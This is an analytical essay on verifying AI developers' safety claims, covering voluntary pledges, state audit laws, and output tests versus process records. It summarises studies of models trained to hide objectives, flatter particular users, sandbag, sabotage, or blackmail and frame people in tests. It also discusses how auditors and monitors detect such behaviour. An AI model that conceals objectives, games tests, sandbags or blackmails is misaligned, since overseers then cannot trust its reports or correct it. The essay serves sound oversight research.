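In September SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord with four commitments but no dates, which followed in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has promised that by December 31, 2026 it will hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due on January 31, 2027. The companies also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

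A company can keep the promise about auditors by signing a contract on December 31, because the pledges are voluntary and set no date for finishing the work. The auditors will also arrive a month before the companies must have standards to audit against. The published deadlines don't specify what the auditors will examine or who will read their findings. OpenAI has presented its embedded evaluations as meeting its commitments under the accord, so an arrangement with limited access may be enough.

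### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first programming model it treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity under its safety framework, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release broke SB 53. It argued that the framework required safeguards against misalignment for a model with this rating and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

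OpenAI disputed this. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only for models with both high cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without human help. It judged from proxy tests that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy.

To settle the dispute, an investigator would read the version of the framework in force on the release date, then look for internal guidance and earlier decisions showing how staff had understood it. If staff had planned months earlier to apply the safeguards to any model rated High for cybersecurity, OpenAI's narrower reading would look like an excuse. If they had used the narrower reading all along, the complaint would be weaker, though a court might still hold the company to the ordinary meaning of what it published.

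If the narrower reading is correct, the investigator would need to know whether the model had long-range autonomy, which is a question about outputs. A laboratory could give the released checkpoint long tasks and see how far it got, but the answer would also depend on what the framework counts as long-range autonomy. The investigator could learn what OpenAI had reason to believe in February from the company's original test logs, but not from a new test with better tools.

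Much of this might be unnecessary if records of the safeguards themselves, such as monitoring logs and software settings, showed that the required protections were running on the day of release, because it would then not matter which reading was right.

SB 53 excuses a false statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, but has no such exception for a company that fails to follow its own framework. If OpenAI failed to follow its framework because it honestly misread it, that could still be a violation. The Midas Project cannot demand OpenAI's records. The Attorney General could subpoena them, and only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. An audit like those Illinois will require could have checked, without a subpoena or lawsuit, whether OpenAI followed its framework.

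### Proposals for stronger checks

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested the idea in a July essay. He proposed a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that can fine American stockbrokers and expel them from the industry under government supervision. An AI body without similar powers would be another evaluator whose findings companies could ignore. It would also mainly check outputs, and would probably test a model too late to learn how it had behaved during training.

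The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require developers to embed outside evaluators in the development process. OpenAI supports the bill. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops the Grok models, has suggested that rival developers test one another's models. Rivals have the necessary skills and little reason to be lenient, but they might exaggerate a competitor's faults or learn its secrets.

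Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, is a more detailed proposal. It calls for a law covering models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research. At least one qualified independent evaluator would publish a review of each developer's tests and risk reports, and a government agency could ask for details of the developer's security. The government could block a release that posed a significant risk of catastrophe, and fines would be tied to worldwide revenue. Federal law would override state laws on these risks only if it were at least as strong as Anthropic's proposal.

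### Disclosure rules or mandatory inspection

Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma that favours starting with disclosure. Governments that regulate AI too early may lock in methods that do not work, but those that wait may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Disclosure rules let officials gather evidence before choosing stricter ones. The shortage of qualified auditors is another reason to start slowly, as is the lack of agreed standards, without which an inspector may end up certifying only paperwork.

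Cost is a weaker objection. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit costs up to $600,000, which is about 0.1% of the revenue at which the state laws treat a developer as large. Inspectors could leak trade secrets, but rules on confidentiality and on-site review can reduce that risk.

Advocates of mandatory inspection can argue that disclosure is useful evidence only if it is accurate. Volkswagen was legally required to list the features that altered its emission controls, but it omitted the one it used to cheat on emissions tests. California will likewise collect summaries of risk assessments, usually without seeing the underlying tests. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audits as a move from transparency to verification, and Anthropic, which supported the state disclosure laws, now argues that transparency alone is no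 longer enough. A legal right of access would also spare evaluators from negotiating for each document, as Apollo had to do with OpenAI.

The shortage of auditors justifies phasing in inspections, as Illinois is doing, but not postponing them indefinitely. Firms are unlikely to train many AI auditors until companies have to hire them. The lack of standards is harder to overcome. All three state disclosure laws penalise companies for breaking their own frameworks, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less or writing vaguely. Audits strengthen that incentive by making it more likely that someone will notice a broken promise. To counter it, a regulator would have to set some minimum tests and safeguards itself, the kind of premature rule that supporters of disclosure want to avoid.

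Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour on their own, and that companies must be required to fix the problems testers find. Rubio-Licht argues that developers should not sell a model that fails its safety tests until they have fixed it. The European Commission can already force a company to withdraw a model. In Illinois, an auditor who finds a serious breach can recommend improvements and the Attorney General can seek a fine, but the Act lets neither of them stop the company from using the model.

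## Which evidence can verify which claim

An auditor hired under the Illinois law, or an official using the European Commission's powers, will have to decide what evidence to ask for, which depends on the claim. The table lists the best evidence for each of the five kinds of claim that developers make. The process column draws on the records, interviews and computing data that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see.

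| Claim about | Best output evidence | Best process evidence | Still unknown with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a model can do | Tests by an outside team that is free to fine-tune the model | Logs of every test run, with the tools and budgets used | Whether better elicitation would reveal more |
| How it tends to behave | Realistic simulations and monitoring of real use | Training data, rewards, and changes staff made after bad results | What it does in situations nobody tried |
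| How well safeguards work | Attacks on the product that customers use | Settings on the release date, and classifier logs compared with traffic | Attacks that nobody has invented yet |
| What the company did | Very little | Dated logs from separate systems, compared with interviews | Events that left no record |
| What the company is not doing | Almost nothing | Accounts of all the chips it owns or rents | Work on chips outside the accounts, or too small to notice |

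### Where tests or records matter more

A claim that a model can do something dangerous is the easiest to verify. AISI let GPT-6.2 Astra try to take over a hardened network and confirmed that it could, and OpenAI's records could have added little. When a developer claims that a model cannot do something, test logs won't prove it, but an inspector can use them to recognise a half-hearted attempt.

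Verifying claims about behaviour depends more on records. An outsider with access to OpenAI's coding simulation could confirm that Astra misbehaved less than Sol in that simulation, but only the training records would show whether OpenAI had trained Astra on very similar ones. If it had, the improvement might not extend to other work.

One successful attack on the public product disproves a claim that nobody can get past its safeguards. Failed attacks prove less, but testers can use records to choose which attacks to try. For example, if the classifier logs contain no entries for one route into the product, testers should try that route first.

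Testing a model is nearly useless for verifying claims about its developer's conduct. In April 2025, a Google spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the latest Gemini model had gone through testing before release, but Google had not yet published a model card for it. Someone could have tested the released model extensively without learning when Google tested it or what results it got.

Claims about what a company is not doing are the hardest to verify, because a single exception anywhere makes them false. A test may eventually expose a lie. If Anthropic released a new model a few weeks after its promised pause in pre-training, people would reasonably ask when it had trained the model. But the pause would already be over. To verify the claim during the pause, someone would have to check how Anthropic is using its chips.

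### The hidden-objective experiment

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether people could find a fault that a model was hiding. Its researchers built a model with a secret objective and asked four teams, who did not know the objective, to investigate it. Each team had different access to the model.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic made the model. Researchers first trained it on invented documents about a nonexistent academic paper. The paper supposedly listed 52 biases shared by all reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training. The biases included a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it did. Its hidden objective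 was to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access helped, because a team may also succeed through skill or luck. Researchers have since replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat the same investigation many times with different access.

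These repeats suggest that the training data mattered most. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that earlier successes at this task relied crucially on that data. In one earlier study, agents used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. The agents succeeded when researchers had built the tool with the model's own training data, and failed when the data used to build it left out the invented documents. Access to the weights was not enough, and the tool may have worked mainly as an indirect way of searching the training data.

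Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then varied how much of the training data the agents could search. Agents that could search only the pre-training data did better than agents that could search all the training data. The agents with full access assumed that the fault came from the later stages of training and spent most of their time looking there. Those with only the pre-training data often searched for "reward model" and found the fake paper almost at once. Human inspectors may also do worse with more records if they start looking in the wrong place.

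The study also found that agents could identify the hidden objective without any training data when they used its new tool, a natural language autoencoder, which translates a model's internal activity into English. In a typical success, an agent asked the model for a recipe, saw it add chocolate, and read a translation that described this as a known bias of reward models. With earlier tools, the researchers had not reliably seen agents succeed without the training data.

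Weights can therefore sometimes substitute for training records, but this case was favourable because the model was trained on documents that named and described its fault. A fault that emerges by accident during training may have no such description for a tool to find.

### Later comparisons of access

Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools on a much larger set of models. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and not to confess to it. An AI agent then investigated each model and submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right.

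With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58% without using the weights. It had a second AI model write many openings for a piece of text, which the model under investigation continued as plain text rather than answering as an assistant. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped on some models, but none did as well overall. One of these, meant to make models more honest, cut the success rate to 22.3%, partly because it led models to admit to faults they did not have.

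One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this behaviour through chat, and none of the tools for reading internal activity helped. The agent found it in 29 of 32 attempts on two of the models with this behaviour after gaining a tool that made a model write the user's side of a conversation. The models invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent learned whom to impersonate.

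These results do not show that a public chat window is enough, because the best tools required control over how the model's text began, which ordinary users do not have. The agent's success also depended heavily on the training method. Averaged across the tools, its success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor would not know which group a real model resembled.

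The investigating agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and often used its tools badly, so a stronger investigator might learn more from the weights. Because none of the tools searched the training data, the benchmark compares two ways of examining a finished model and does not measure what development records would add.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's pre-release audit on an easier case, models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide it. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and accused neither of the two harmless models. The sandbagging contest was a harder case because the models concealed their abilities, and testers who relied on inputs and outputs did badly. *AI Integrity* (2026) predicts that input-output tests will also miss backdoors and sophisticated secret loyalties, and recommends both examining the weights and auditing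 the training data.

An agreement that promises "white-box access" may not cover both a model's weights and the data and methods that produced them. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for both. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) uses it only for the model's internals, and calls access to code, documents and data "outside-the-box". An auditor should list the required records by name, because a company could hand over the weights, withhold the training data and still say it had kept its promise.

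### How much a second check adds

A hypothetical example shows when combining a test with an inspection is worthwhile. Suppose developers make 10,000 claims, 10% of them false. True claims pass the output test 95% of the time. Half of the false claims have faults that show during testing, and these claims pass 20% of the time. The other half have hidden faults, perhaps because the model recognises the test, and pass 90% of the time.

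The test passes 8,550 of the 9,000 true claims. It also passes 100 of the 500 false claims whose fault shows and 450 of the 500 whose fault is hidden. The chance that a claim which has passed is false is therefore

550 ÷ (8,550 + 550) ≈ 6.0%.

The test has removed most of the false claims with visible faults, so more than four-fifths of the remaining false claims have hidden ones. An inspection's value now depends almost entirely on how well it detects hidden faults. The table compares two inspections that both pass 90% of true claims and 40% of false claims with visible faults. The first also passes 40% of false claims with hidden faults, while the second passes 90% of them.

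| Checks passed | True claims left | False claims left | Chance that a claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Output test | 8,550 | 550 | 6.0% |
| Output test and first inspection | 7,695 | 220 | 2.8% |
| Output test and second inspection | 7,695 | 445 | 5.5% |

Two checks help most when they miss different things. If a model sandbagged a test, an inspector who read only the developer's test logs would be misled in the same way as the tester. An inspector who examined the training data and rewards might see the cause of the fault even if the model behaved perfectly in the test.

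Repeating the output test, with the same pass rates and independent results, would lower the chance of a false claim to 5.0%. That is slightly better than the second inspection and much worse than the first.

A tester and an inspector may both miss the same fault because it is hard to detect by either method. Safety engineers have had a similar problem with software. One way to make a critical computer more reliable is to have separate teams write different versions of its program, so that one version can work correctly where another fails. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite experiments in which this helped much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. Some inputs are difficult to handle, and programmers working separately tend to get the same ones wrong.

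Adding checks also causes more true claims to fail. In the example, 1,305 of the 9,000 true claims, or 14.5%, fail the test, the inspection or both. A failure should therefore lead to further investigation before anyone accuses the developer of making a false claim. These pass rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for inspections of AI developers.

### Whether following good practice shows anything

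The example depends on inspectors being able to distinguish a true safety claim from a false one. A sceptic can object that AI developers have no equivalent of a dairy's validated pasteurisation temperature, because no known way of building a model reliably makes it safe. Following every step of a safety framework may therefore show only that the developer made an effort.

Engineers have argued for decades about the same problem in software for aircraft and nuclear plants. For airliners, a common requirement was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

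Littlewood and Strigini showed that testing cannot establish such a low rate. If a program has run for t<sub>0</sub> hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t<sub>0</sub> ÷ (t<sub>0</sub> + t).

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, it has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. To have an even chance of a billion more hours without a failure, testers would first need to run it for a billion hours without one, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine.

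Regulators therefore asked manufacturers to follow good practice, but Littlewood and Strigini found that this could not fill the gap either. Suppose a company has used the same method for n products and all of them met the required standard. If every possible success rate was equally likely at the start, the probability that the next product will also meet it is

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

After ten successes in a row, the formula gives the next product an 11/12 chance of success, or an 8% chance of failure. This is optimistic because the formula assumes that the new product resembles the old ones. An AI developer is in a worse position because its methods change with each model and it cannot be sure that the earlier models were successes. Littlewood and Strigini thought that good test results combined with a good record would justify more confidence than either alone, though not dramatically more.

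*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a retrospective, still found little hard evidence that the recommended practices worked. It warned against retreating into "compliance-based schemes", which give companies little reason to find out what does work. It also argued that good practice is evidence that a program may have no faults at all, but not evidence for any particular failure rate. This makes the objection stronger for AI, because developers acknowledge that their models sometimes misbehave, and the question is how often and how badly.

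The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) accepted much of this argument. It concluded that even the best possible process can produce seriously flawed software, and that a program can follow its specification exactly and still be dangerous. In 1993 an Airbus landing at Warsaw in heavy wind skimmed along the wet runway for nine seconds before its reverse thrust became available, then overran the runway and hit an embankment. The software had worked as specified, blocking reverse thrust until both sets of landing gear were pressed down. A developer that complies perfectly with a badly written safety framework may have a similar problem.

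The Council still called a rigorous process "essential for preserving the chain of dependability evidence", although not evidence of dependability in itself. For example, records can show that the software in use is the version engineers tested.

The best reply to the sceptic is that in AI, too, an inspector can use facts about the process to judge how far to trust a test, even if nobody knows which process makes a model safe. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes an Anthropic test in which a model could further its goals by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

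The researchers tried two ways of reducing this. In one, they trained the model on tens of thousands of scenarios much like the test. With carefully written responses, this cut the rate to about 3%, and more data cut it to about 1%. In the other, they trained the model on conversations in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas. This worked equally well on the test with a twenty-eighth of the data, and the model did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

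Someone who saw only the two test scores would have judged the models equally safe. The training records would show that one developer had in effect trained its model for the test. This has also happened with a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic trained it on scenarios like the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations unlike its training it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

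This reply to the sceptic is limited because evidence that a developer did not train on the test removes only one reason to doubt the score, although evidence that it did is a good reason to distrust it. Process evidence is therefore better at exposing a weak safety argument than at completing a strong one. The sceptic's objection does not apply to claims about conduct, such as a company's claim that it tested a model before using it.

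The National Research Council recommended filling the remaining gap by analysing the software itself, including with mathematical proofs about the most critical parts. Nobody can yet do this for the behaviour of a frontier model. The tool that translates a model's activity into English is a step towards this, but its translations sometimes contain false details, so the researchers confirm important findings by other methods.

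A developer can also depend less on a claim if nobody can verify it. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidance for British nuclear plants under which designers could never assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. A plant that needed to be safer than that had to have separate protection. Similarly, an AI developer that cannot show that its model will never misbehave could limit what the model can reach and use a separate system to monitor it. Outsiders could then check the limits by trying to get past them and by reading the access logs, which is easier than establishing how the model would behave without the limits.
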